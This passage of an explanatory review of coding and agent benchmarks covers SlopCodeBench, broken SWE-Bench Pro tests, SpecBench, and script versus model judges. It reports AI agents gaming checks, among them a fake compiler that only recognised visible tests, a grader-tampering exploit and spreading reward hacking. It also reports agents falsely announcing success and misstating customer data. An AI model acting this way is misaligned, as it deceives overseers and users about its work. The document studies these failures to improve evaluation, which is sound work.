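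One FrontierCode task is to write a function called LOG_WARNING and send every warning in a C++ program through it. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first through the new function and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The printed text is the same as if every line had gone through LOG_WARNING, so a test of the output passes. But if a developer later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of each warning will end up there. A test could detect this by temporarily redirecting LOG_WARNING and checking that every line follows, but its author would have to foresee the shortcut. A maintainer could notice it by reading the diff.

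### Code that the agent must extend

Clumsy code matters largely because somebody will have to change it later, and a benchmark that ends after one patch can't measure how much harder that change will be. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) makes the agent build on its own code in 36 problems, each a series of three to eight specifications, or checkpoints (196 in all). The agent starts with an empty folder, writes a program for the first specification, and then extends it for each later one. It sees the new specification and the existing code, but not its earlier conversation or the tests. The specifications cover only the program's inputs and outputs, so the agent decides how to organise the code.

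In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching code. The tool handles only Python at first, then JavaScript and C++ as well. Later checkpoints add searches by code structure, automatic corrections, and finally three more languages. An agent that scattered Python-specific logic through its first version has to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

A checkpoint counts as strictly solved if the program passes all of that checkpoint's tests and all those from earlier checkpoints. GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models, solving 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%). No model solved a whole problem. The measure is harsh because an agent that never repairs an early mistake fails every later checkpoint. GPT-5.5's rate was 28.1% without the earlier tests and 66.8% on the core tests alone, which cover behaviour that the specification mentions or shows. Across all models,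 the core rate fell from 64.6% to 35.5% over the course of a problem, while the cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. TechRadar's *What AI coding benchmarks still miss about software quality* gives a strict rate of 0.5% by the final checkpoint for the benchmark's first version, which had 20 problems.

Orlanski and colleagues also reduced two aspects of code quality to scripts. Verbosity is the share of lines that either match one of 137 wasteful patterns or duplicate other lines. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. It builds on cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and is roughly the number of decisions in it plus one:

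mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

A function of 100 lines with complexity 16 has a mass of 160. Ten functions of 16 lines with complexity 4 have a mass of 16 each, also 160 in total. A program made of these eleven functions has an erosion of 0.5.

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to a program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 while its complexity rose from 13 to 92. Each of seven command-line options had its own nearly identical pair of branches, although one shared helper could have handled them all.

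The agents' code had an average erosion of 0.68 and verbosity of 0.44, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion also rose over time in 53% of the human projects with enough history to compare, and verbosity in 68%, which is not far below the agents' figure. But the agents' verbosity grew more than six times as fast per step. This ratio is only a rough guide, because each checkpoint adds a whole requirement to a small new program, while the human samples are commits from the histories of maintained projects.

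It is also unclear how well these measures predict how a team's next change will go. Erosion barely correlated with the pass rate at the following checkpoint (−0.018) and correlated only weakly with that checkpoint's cost (0.167). A plain count of lines correlated more strongly with both (−0.212 and 0.502). Eroded code might still slow down human maintainers, but no people worked on the agents' programs in this experiment. As a completion criterion, a verbosity limit would wrongly fail some respected software. Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library of AI models, has a verbosity score of 0.451, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate file for each family of models and so repeats a lot of code.

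With a prompt that listed bad coding habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but its strict solve rate also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Such prompts generally made the agents' initial code cleaner but did not slow the later decline in quality.

Newer models have improved unevenly. GPT-6 Astra has the highest strict rate on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, at 16.3%, only three checkpoints ahead of GPT-5.5. Its verbosity (0.158) is below the average for the human projects, but its erosion (0.559) is still well above theirs.

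The Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy* describes a less controlled trial at HumanLayer, which sells tools for supervising coding agents and so has an interest in the result. For three or four months, its developers let agents build a system with little oversight and deliberately left questionable code in place to see whether the agents could recover. The system reached 30,000 to 40,000 lines, with four processes passing messages through several channels, and the company eventually archived all of it.

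## What goes wrong with the tests themselves in SWE-Bench Pro and SpecBench

When maintainers refuse a patch that passed its tests, the tests may have been too weak, or the maintainers may have wanted something no test could check. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, and reported that about 30% of its public tasks were broken. Some tests accepted unfinished work, but most of the faults caused tests to reject work that did what the task asked.

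### OpenAI's audit

SWE-Bench Pro resembles SWE-bench Verified but has longer tasks from a wider range of software. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, each task comes from a commit, a saved change to a project's code, that fixed a bug or added a feature. The agent must make an equivalent change without seeing the original or the tests. The tests that failed on the old code but passed after the original change should show whether the agent has done the job, and those that passed both before and after should show whether it has broken anything else. Experts wrote a problem statement and a list of requirements for each task, and people checked that the tests were relevant and gave consistent results.

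OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026, when it stopped using SWE-bench Verified because of similar faults. Verified had also been through human review. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, three experts had examined each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and only 500 were kept.

The July audit began with an automated filter that read each task's instructions, tests and attempts by models. It flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, investigator agents based on Codex opened the project's files, ran its tests and studied how models had failed. Access to the project helped them distinguish real gaps in the instructions from those a programmer could fill by reading nearby code. After the agents had made several independent passes, a researcher read their summaries and made the final judgement. In the other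 review, five experienced engineers examined each task and formed an opinion from the instructions, the tests and the original solution before looking at the automated analysis.

The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). The engineers' labels overlapped with the agents' fault categories in 74% of cases. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the true share could be higher. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that outsiders can't check OpenAI's totals task by task, because it didn't publish the label for each task.

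### Four kinds of fault

OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds. The invented examples below apply them to the online shop's refund feature.

| Fault | Invented example | Error it causes |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict test | The task asks for a clear refusal, but the test accepts only the words "Approval required" | False rejection of any other clear wording |
| Underspecified prompt | The test requires an email to the customer after each refund, which the task never mentions | False rejection of an endpoint that does everything the task asks |
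| Low-coverage test | The task requires approval above $500, but every test sends a $20 refund | False acceptance of an endpoint that ignores approval |
| Misleading prompt | The task says to leave postage out when applying the limit, but the test includes it | False rejection of an endpoint that follows the task |

An overly strict test and an underspecified prompt are often the same problem, in which the test requires something the prompt doesn't state. The shop could fix the refusal test by accepting other wordings or by adding the required words to the task.

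A misleading prompt is harder to classify. If the prompt states the shop's policy correctly, the test rejects correct work and may also accept faulty work. If the test is correct, the rejected endpoint is wrong, but the agent did what the shop told it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a real case from the OpenLibrary project, where the task asked for a single space and the hidden test required two.

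Low-coverage tests are the main source of false acceptance, and the two reviews differed most over how common they are. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Both figures may be too low because the filter relied partly on records of failures, and a faulty patch that passes the tests produces no such record.

An earlier audit, the February 2026 LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, started from 100 randomly chosen tasks. It used Claude to analyse them and found many tests that barely checked the required function. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, was to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an email address. The post suggests that the benchmark's collection method picked up any commit that changed a test, even if the author had only adjusted an old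 test to fit the new code. In another task, a test required the operator "is not one of" to return false for a value missing from the list, so an agent that implemented the operator correctly would fail.

Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, tried to measure both errors. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company took 30 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks and had a model judge whether agents' patches solved them. The tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. Datacurve has an interest in the result, and the model judge could have been wrong, but the higher rate of false rejections fits OpenAI's findings.

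### What a score of 80.3% can contain

The best pass rate on the 731 tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task and no broken one would score 70%. At least 10.3 points of the higher score, or about 75 tasks, must therefore come from broken tasks:

80.3 − (100 − 30) = 10.3

The minimum would be 7.7 points using the agents' count of broken tasks and 14.4 using the engineers' count. The real figure is probably higher, since it equals the minimum only if the model passed every task that wasn't broken.

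At the other extreme, if the model passed every broken task, it earned the remaining 50.3 points from sound ones, a success rate of 72% (50.3/70) on those tasks. A score of 80.3% is therefore consistent with any success rate on sound tasks from 72% to 100%. The early score of 23.3% was no sign of a problem, because every pass could have come from a sound task.

An agent may deserve its pass on a broken task. If the test is too strict, the agent may have written a correct patch that happened to match the original. It may also have remembered the original from its training, or found it. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from a project's commit history. The 10.3 points are therefore a minimum for passes that are weak evidence of a model's ability, though some of the patches may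 be correct.

### Why finding these faults takes judgement

Every test in SWE-Bench Pro is a scripted check whose results anyone can reproduce. But OpenAI needed models and people to read the tasks to find out whether those results were correct.

An auditor can show fairly easily that a test is too weak, using one patch that passes and an input on which that patch plainly misbehaves. Showing that a test is too strict is harder. As Aggarwal and Hu (2026) explain in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, a patch that fails may be wrong, or it may be correct and the test too strict. To find out which, someone has to compare the patch with instructions written in ordinary language.

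Aggarwal and Hu had two model judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's instructions and tests. The judges considered whether the tests would accept every correct fix that a developer might reasonably write without having seen the tests or the original solution. If both judges thought they would not, the task counted as overspecified. One such task, from Django, was to stop a date selector from crashing when someone entered an enormous year. The test required the selector to return exactly "0-0-0", which was not in the instructions. A fix that returned the date as entered, as the selector already did for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

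On tasks with known answers, the judges caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. They then flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro. The 4% was measured on clear cases in Verified, so the judges' false alarm rate on Pro is unknown. When the researchers repeated the same run on 138 tasks, the combined verdict changed on six.

Aggarwal and Hu also tested the flags by running code. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged requirements in Verified, usually by editing about a dozen lines. The new tests still had to reject the unrepaired code and accept both the original solution and the patches that had passed before. Of 2,186 failed patches on the flagged tasks, 61% passed or would have counted as solved under the loosened tests. Loosening any test lets more patches pass, so for comparison they also required the model to loosen tests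 that neither judge had flagged. Under those loosened tests, 29% of failed patches passed.

The difference supports the judges, but it doesn't show that 61% of the patches were correct, since a loosened test can pass faulty patches. METR's maintainers rarely found good work among patches that had failed the grader, which is another reason for caution. But they were deciding whether to merge a patch, which requires more than resolving the issue.

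Strengthening a weak test risks making it reject correct patches. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthens tests in two stages. It first finds the code that a patch affects and writes tests for the parts that no existing test reaches. It then creates plausible but wrong patches that pass the tests, and writes new tests to reject them. Aggarwal and Hu report that the stronger tests reject about 20% of the patches that the original tests accepted from 30 leading entries on SWE-Bench Verified.

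Some of those patches could be valid solutions that differ from the original. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 patches judged correct. Of these, 45 differed in their text from the developers' own, and some changed a different part of the program. A new test based on the developers' version may enforce a choice that didn't matter. *SWE-ABS* tries to keep such choices out of its tests, but someone still has to decide which choices matter.

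### When the agent works towards the test

The agents in SWE-Bench Pro couldn't see the tests used to grade them. In ordinary use, a developer often gives the agent a test suite and lets it work until every test passes. A pass is then weaker evidence that the code is correct, even if the suite is stable and nobody cheats.

Suppose a test suite catches 90% of faulty programs, and an agent attempts 100 jobs once each. It does 50 of them correctly, and the other 50 are beyond its ability. The 50 correct programs pass along with 5 faulty ones, so 91% of the passing programs are correct (50/55).

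Now let the agent rewrite each failed program, up to 20 attempts in all. If every faulty version has an independent 10% chance of passing, the number of impossible jobs that end with a pass is:

50 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) ≈ 44

Only 53% of the passing programs (50 of 94) are now correct. The developer could already expect 50% of the jobs to be correct before the agent ran any tests, so the developer learns almost nothing from a pass. The agent keeps changing the code until some version passes, even if that version has errors the tests don't catch.

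Real agents read which tests failed and why, rather than rewriting programs at random. This helps them find the underlying fault, but it also lets them repair only the failing example. A later faulty version may therefore be much more likely to pass than the first. Older programs for automatic repair, which generated huge numbers of candidate patches, had the same problem. Wu and colleagues describe an analysis of two of them in which wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. A program that stopped at an early passing patch found fewer correct repairs when it had more candidates to search.

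### What SpecBench measured

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Weco AI, measures how far agents' results on visible tests overstate the quality of their work. Its 30 programming tasks range in size from a parser for a common data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

For each job, the agent gets a written specification, some starter code and a visible test suite that it can run as often as it likes. Each visible test mostly covers one feature. The held-out tests combine features in the way a user would. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, while a held-out test does both in the same query. The specification already requires these combinations to work, and the reference solution passes both suites. The researchers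 subtract one pass rate from the other:

gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on held-out tests

The experiments included about 2,000 runs of three coding agents: Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6. An outer program repeatedly prompted the agent for improvements, using one of three strategies to choose which version to develop further.

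Scores on the visible tests were close to 100% in most settings, but scores on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code's average gap between the two was 43 to 48 points, depending on the strategy. Models that scored higher on a general-knowledge exam had smaller gaps. The models date from May 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

The worst gaps were wider on larger jobs. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeded, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The worst gap was 21 points among jobs with under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those with over 25,000. Size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it is a poor predictor of the gap in any single run.

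Four programs show how differently a gap can arise.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| A database | 100% | 35% | Features worked separately but not together |
| A C compiler that only recognised the visible tests | 97% | 0% | It could not compile programs |
| An earlier compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | It was real but incomplete |
| Claude's C Compiler, built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | It accepted invalid programs |

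The fake compiler is the clearest case of gaming, or exploiting the check instead of doing the job. The outer program had a real compiler available but selected the fake one because it scored higher on the visible tests. Deliberate exploits like this were rare in SpecBench, but accepting one can lead other agents to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

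The database is more typical. The agent had written separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. When a query joined two tables and grouped the result by a column from the second, the grouping code couldn't find that column. The agent could pass each visible test by making one feature work, so it had no reason to build the shared structure that the features needed.

### Gaming and difficulty in the same gap

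An agent could have a positive "reward hacking gap", as Zhao and colleagues call their measure, without having gamed the visible tests. The held-out tests combine several features and are probably harder, so an honest but limited programmer would also do worse on them. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless treat any positive gap as a sign of gaming. To separate gaming from difficulty, they would need to compare agents that had worked towards the visible tests with agents that had never seen them.

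One SpecBench experiment gives limited evidence about what causes the gap. It added tests of combined features to the visible suite, which should close the gap if the agents had only lacked a reason to make features work together. On one database job, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that job has only 11 held-out tests, so the change amounts to about three tests. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly moved on several other jobs. Some agents evidently could not build what the extra tests required.

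The gap for Claude's C Compiler has a different cause. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 186,000-line compiler under human supervision, working towards a standard suite of more than 900 C programs and never towards SpecBench's tests. The compiler failed about 50 of SpecBench's 299 held-out tests. Nearly all the failures were among the 61 tests that check whether a compiler rejects invalid programs, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The standard suite contains only valid programs, so it could not have revealed this fault.

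The compiler's score of 83.3% is also inflated, because SpecBench took 150 of its held-out tests from the same standard suite that Claude had used while writing the compiler. The other agents had not seen those tests.

### What held-out tests and protected files restore

A held-out suite helps because the agent could not tailor its work to it. In the example with 100 jobs, 94 programs passed the visible tests, and 44 of them were faulty. Suppose a held-out suite also catches 90% of faulty programs, and the faults it misses are unrelated to those the visible suite misses. If the harness runs it once on each program, about 4 of the 44 faulty programs pass, and 92% of the accepted programs are correct.

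Reserving checks for the final assessment has no benefit if the harness keeps returning their failures to the agent, even if it reports only "failed". The same applies to the generated inputs in a rewrite. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend recording which checks influenced the choice of a patch and which the team reserved for the final assessment.

Hiding tests doesn't help if the agent's code can interfere with the grading. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. The graders ran their tests in an environment that the agent or its patch could modify, and accepted whatever result came out. To prevent this, the harness should copy the agent's work into a clean environment, run its own copy of the tests there, and determine the verdict outside the agent's control.

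Protecting the test files is part of this, but permanently banning edits to them would be impractical. If the shop raises its approval limit from $500 to $800, the old test at $500.01 has to change. Republic World's *AI-Generated Code Has a Testing Problem. Here's How to Address It* suggests that for critical work, teams keep a separate set of tests that the agent can't change without a person's approval. It also suggests running the tests on refund code with the approval check removed. A suite that sends only $20 refunds would still pass, which would show that it doesn't test the approval check. Protecting the files would leave that gap in place.

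Zhang and colleagues use a more general form of this test on SWE-bench Verified. They delete one line that the original solution added and check whether the official tests fail. When the result contradicts what they expected, a person works out why, since the deleted line may have been unnecessary.

Holding tests out also makes overly strict ones more harmful. Suppose the task asks for one space but a test requires two. An agent that can see the test can add the second space and move on. If the test is hidden, the agent can't discover the requirement, and the harness may keep rejecting a correct program until the budget runs out. A team should therefore review its hidden tests against the written task before using them to decide when an agent may stop.

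## Scripts compared with model judges on desktop, app and customer-service tasks

The faulty tests in SWE-Bench Pro show that a scripted check can be wrong every time it runs. Model judges also make mistakes, so a developer choosing between the two needs to know how often each is wrong on the same tasks. Several 2026 studies measured this on tasks that change something other than code, such as a spreadsheet, a payment app or an airline's reservations.

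### The same checklists on 120 desktop runs

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 tasks for agents that operate desktop software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. The tasks cover 33 programs and have an average of 6.9 checklist items each. An AI agent wrote the scripts, which inspect each program's data to check whether each item has been met. In a spreadsheet task about sales commissions, for example, the scripts check whether two headers are bold, whether a certain cell contains an IF formula, and whether that formula gives the expected rate.

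Human annotators graded 120 completed runs against checklists. The scripts and a model judge then graded the same runs against the same checklists.

| Agreement with the human verdict | Scripts | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| On single checklist items | 97.3% | 92.2% |
| On whole tasks | 113 of 120 (94%) | 95 of 120 (79%) |

A gap of 5 points on single items became a gap of 15 points on whole tasks, because a task counts as finished only if every item passes. Suppose an agent has done everything right on a task with seven items. One wrong "no" is then enough to reject the work. If errors on different items are independent, the chance of getting all seven right is:

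Scripts: 0.973⁷ ≈ 83%

Model judge: 0.922⁷ ≈ 57%

Both did better than this in practice. Errors probably cluster in the same difficult tasks. Also, when the agent really failed, a checker can misjudge one item and still reach the right verdict because of another. The all-or-nothing rule also lowers agents' scores. GPT-5.4 passed 88.4% of the checks on an average task but completed only 68.3% of the tasks.

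The judge worked mainly from images. It read the agent's reasoning and actions to pick the steps most likely to contain evidence for each item, then looked at the screenshots from those steps. It could ask for more if those weren't enough. In one run, the agent had to type "alpha" and "beta" into two neighbouring cells but typed both into one. On a screenshot with thin grid lines, this looks almost the same as the correct result. A script that reads the cells finds both words in one and nothing in the other.

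Screenshots also work badly for terminals, which show only the latest lines of output. An error message may have scrolled out of view by the time the harness takes the screenshot. A script can read the log or check whether the command's expected output file exists.

### Repairs and exclusions behind the scripts' score

The scripts reached 94% only after some of them were repaired. Before the comparison, Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and had a model evaluate each run independently of the scripts. The model and the scripts disagreed about at least one item in 159 runs, and the researchers' analysis found the script at fault in 76 of those. An automated process repaired 68 of the 76, usually at the first attempt. The unrepaired scripts agreed with the human annotators on 85.2% of the 120 runs, about six points more than the model judge.

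One faulty script checked a task in darktable, a program for organising photographs. The agent imported three pictures, gave each a star rating and tagged them all "batch_processed", as instructed, but the script failed four of the ten items. It looked for tag names in a database file where darktable no longer keeps them, and counted the resulting query error as a missing tag. The model, which examined the agent's steps, the screenshots and the final state, correctly passed all ten items. Recording the crashed query as "unknown", as Gao does with crashed tests, would have avoided the false rejection.

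Wei and colleagues also left out 17 tasks because scripts could not reliably check at least one item in each. For example, a script can confirm that a diagram contains two boxes and an arrow, but it may not be able to confirm that the arrow visibly joins the right boxes. The 120 runs therefore come from tasks that suit scripts. On the excluded tasks, a model judge given the picture might well have done better.

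A model judge that is wrong on a fifth of tasks can still help developers debug a script. When the two disagree during development, they can investigate and fix whichever is wrong. The script can then give the verdicts alone.

### Agents that announce success after failing

A judge that reads a transcript usually finds the agent's account of the result at the end. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures how often agents claim to have finished a job they failed, which it calls a false success, and whether model judges detect this. A false success becomes a false acceptance if the harness or the judge accepts the claim.

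In tau2-bench, an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecom company. The agent can look up and change records, and a program compares their final state with the one the task required. Advani collected 9,876 tau2-bench runs by models from eight families, of which 1,730 had failed, and used a text search to sort the failures by their closing messages. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed" counted as a claim of completion, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as admitting failure.

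By this measure, 616 of the failures (36%) were false successes, 753 were honest failures and 361 were unclear. Human labels agreed with the search on 91.5% of a sample of 200. "False success" means only that the run failed and the agent sounded as if it had finished. An agent that paid a refund of the wrong amount and announced it would also count as a false success, even though a refund does appear in the database.

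False successes made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and shop tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks. In telecom, the simulated customer can check the state of the service independently of the agent, which may discourage or correct false claims. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, since there were only 15 telecom cases and the domains differ in other ways.

The other benchmark, AppWorld, gives agents errands in simulated email, calendar, payment, music and shopping apps. The agents write code that calls the apps, and finish by recording "success" or "fail" in a database. Programs then test whether the apps ended up in the right state. If the agent recorded "success" but the tests failed, the success was false, which makes false successes easy to identify without interpreting any prose.

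Advani's figure of 75.8% for AppWorld covers only failed runs in which the agent had reported a result. Advani also left out two of the four agent designs because they never recorded "fail", so their reports carried no information. That left 1,879 runs, and the agent had reported "success" in 1,425 of them.

A harness that must decide whether to accept an agent's success report needs a different figure, the share of such reports that are false. These two designs reported success 2,014 times, so about 71% of those reports were false. They used older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 3 and DeepSeekCoder), and a better agent would fail less often. Among the newer models on tau2-bench, false successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to infer that an action must have worked instead of checking.

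### How judges missed the false successes

Advani tested five judge models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) on about 300 tau2-bench runs. Each judge read the transcript and answered yes or no with a confidence level. The study scores the judges by AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher probability of failure than a randomly chosen genuine success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

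Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved the best score, 0.64, when it read transcripts without the agent's closing message. With the message included, it scored 0.58. A checklist telling the judge to verify the tool calls and their results did not change that score. Supplying the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, raised it to 0.63. Missing information therefore explains little of the failure in this test, unlike in the spreadsheet example.

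The wording of the closing message seems to explain more. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges gave failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower to runs that ended with confident claims than to runs that ended with an apology or a handover. That comparison did not account for whether a run had succeeded, but among failed runs alone, all five judges also tended to rate runs that falsely claimed success as less likely to have failed than runs that admitted failure.

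AppWorld runs have no closing message, so the judges saw only the list of calls to the apps. According to Advani, the judges took long, complicated sequences of calls as a sign of completion, even when the agent had only looked things up. Reminding the judges that reading data can't complete a task that requires a change raised GPT-4o's AUROC from 0.39 to 0.54 but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.37 to 0.27.

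Those AppWorld scores are weaker evidence than they appear. The sample had 100 false successes, 100 admitted failures and no successful runs. The judges had to decide whether the agent had completed its task, and the right answer was "no" all 200 times. A perfect judge would have given every run the same answer and scored 0.5. The scores can show that something irrelevant influenced the judges, but not how well the judges tell finished work from unfinished work.

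Advani also trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the tau2-bench transcripts. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training, well above any judge. The study reports that when each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. That comparison exaggerates the difference because the published recall and precision imply that about 45% of the judge's sample were false successes, compared with 7% of the classifier's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its sample could catch only about 22% of the false successes.

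The classifier is no better suited to deciding when an agent may stop. Half of the runs it flagged at that setting were sound. A classifier trained on airline conversations did much worse on the shop's, and one trained on the shop's did much worse on the airline's (AUROC 0.67 to 0.70). The classifier also relies on the style of a transcript, so rewording can change its verdict. When Advani had GPT-4o rewrite 50 admissions of failure as confident reports, the verdict changed on ten. For important decisions, Advani recommends comparing the agent's claims directly with the state of the system.

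### The right database and the wrong procedure

A check of the final state can also accept work that it should reject. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined successful runs on τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. They found many cases of what they call corrupt success, in which the agent reached the right final state but broke the company's rules or misinformed the customer along the way.

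One customer claimed to be a Gold member and demanded extra compensation for a delayed flight. The agent looked up her profile, which listed her as a "regular" member, but then transferred her to a human employee with a summary that described her as a Gold member and asked for an exception. The grader checked only that the agent had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged, so the run received full marks. The employee might have paid her compensation she was not entitled to.

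In another run, the agent moved a passenger to the correct flight but told him that it left at 5 pm, when the airline's data gave the departure time as 11 pm. The passenger could have waited six hours at the airport, but the run counted as a success because the reservation was right.

Cao and colleagues added six conditions to the benchmark's own test:

- The agent's actions must comply with the company's policy.
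- Its statements about the policy must be accurate.
- It must have done what it says it did.
- It must report data from the system correctly.
- It must respect the customer's explicit wishes.
- It must answer the customer's questions or explain why it can't.

Each condition has the value 1 if the agent met it and 0 if it did not. The stricter result is the product:

strict success = success × c₁ × c₂ × c₃ × c₄ × c₅ × c₆

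A single zero therefore cancels the success. The researchers ran each task four times with three models as the agent.

| Agent | Retail, original | Retail, strict | Airline, original | Airline, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

About 27% of GPT-5's successes and 76% to 78% of Mistral's broke at least one condition. The extra conditions also reversed the order of Kimi and Mistral in retail, because the model with the higher original score broke the rules more often.

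The size of the drop depends partly on how strict the conditions are. An unanswered question cancels a success just as an unauthorised payment does, though a company might be willing to tolerate an unanswered question. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by their operational risk. The total also covers very different kinds of error. In the airline runs the researchers read by hand, GPT-5's most common violation was taking an action the policy didn't allow, whereas Mistral's was reporting data incorrectly, including wrong refund totals and an invented flight.

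### Checking the judge that supplied the conditions

GPT-5 decided whether each run met the six conditions. It received the company's policy, the task's correct answer and the whole transcript, whereas the /goal evaluator judges from the conversation alone. GPT-5 also had to identify the turn in which each violation occurred. The researchers then used several methods to check the violations it reported.

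When the judge accused the agent of an unnecessary or forbidden action, a program checked the accusation indirectly by comparing the agent's actions with those the task required. It found extra actions in 60 of the 67 cases where the judge alleged an unnecessary action and 155 of the 171 where it alleged a forbidden one. An extra action is not always a violation, so this only partly supports the accusations. People reviewed 150 random accusations of other kinds of error and confirmed 134 (89%).

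The researchers also read all 131 airline runs that the judge had marked as corrupt successes and confirmed 124. The seven false alarms make little difference to the scores. GPT-5's drop from 0.60 to 0.44 comes from 32 runs, two of which were false alarms, so correcting them would raise its score to 0.45.

All of these checks measure precision, the share of the judge's flags that were correct. They can't reveal violations the judge missed, because people read only the runs it had flagged. Estimating those would require reviewing a sample of the runs it had cleared. GPT-5 was also one of the agents under test, so any leniency towards its own work would have made its strict score too high, and these checks would not have detected it.

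The evidence the judge needed was already in the transcript, which showed the customer's real membership level and the flight's real departure time alongside the agent's false statements. Advani's judges also had the tool results, but they had to give a single verdict on the whole run. Judging one condition at a time, with the policy at hand, may be easier, but the studies used different models and measures, so their results can't confirm this.

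### Procedural rules that a program can check

A script could check some of these conditions. For example, it can check from the record of tool calls whether an agent looked up a reservation before changing it. It could also compare the membership level in a handover note with the one in the customer's profile, but only if its author had foreseen that an agent might get this wrong.

Payments are easier to check with a script if the company plans for it. In one run, a customer agreed to pay $69 and Mistral charged $209. If the agent had to record the approved amount in a separate field before every payment, a script could compare that amount with the charge and block the payment if they differed. Without such a field, the customer's consent is recorded only in the conversation, and a model has to find it there.

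Reducing a condition to something a program can check may change its meaning. *AgentLTL* (2026) describes programs that check whether agents followed the right procedure, and compares one of them with a model judge on 1,917 runs. The program used the tool record to test whether an answer was based on what the agent had found. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read the same record and decided whether it supported every factual claim.

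The program and the judge agreed on 77.6% of the answers, but because both rejected most answers, they would have agreed on about 75% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.09. The program accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge 6.4%, and these figures imply that both accepted only about 2.5%. Replacing one with the other would therefore change which answers count as grounded.

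### A correct refusal and a booking nobody expected

The τ-bench database check can also reject good work. In one task, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel or change a cheap ticket, which the airline's policy did not allow. The agent rightly refused both requests, then offered to sell her a new ticket for a later date at $186, and she accepted.

The simulated customer ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the booking, and the run received full marks. If the agent had made the booking, the run would have failed, because the benchmark expected the database to stay unchanged. Yet the rules allowed the agent to sell a new ticket, and the task's written assertions forbade only cancelling or changing the old one. The agent did commit a real violation earlier, when it tried to transfer the customer after she had refused a transfer.

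A narrower script would check that the old reservation is unchanged and that the customer approved any new booking. It would accept both outcomes, but whoever wrote it would have to anticipate the new booking. Cao and colleagues found this problem only by reading the transcript.

### Judges that can open the files

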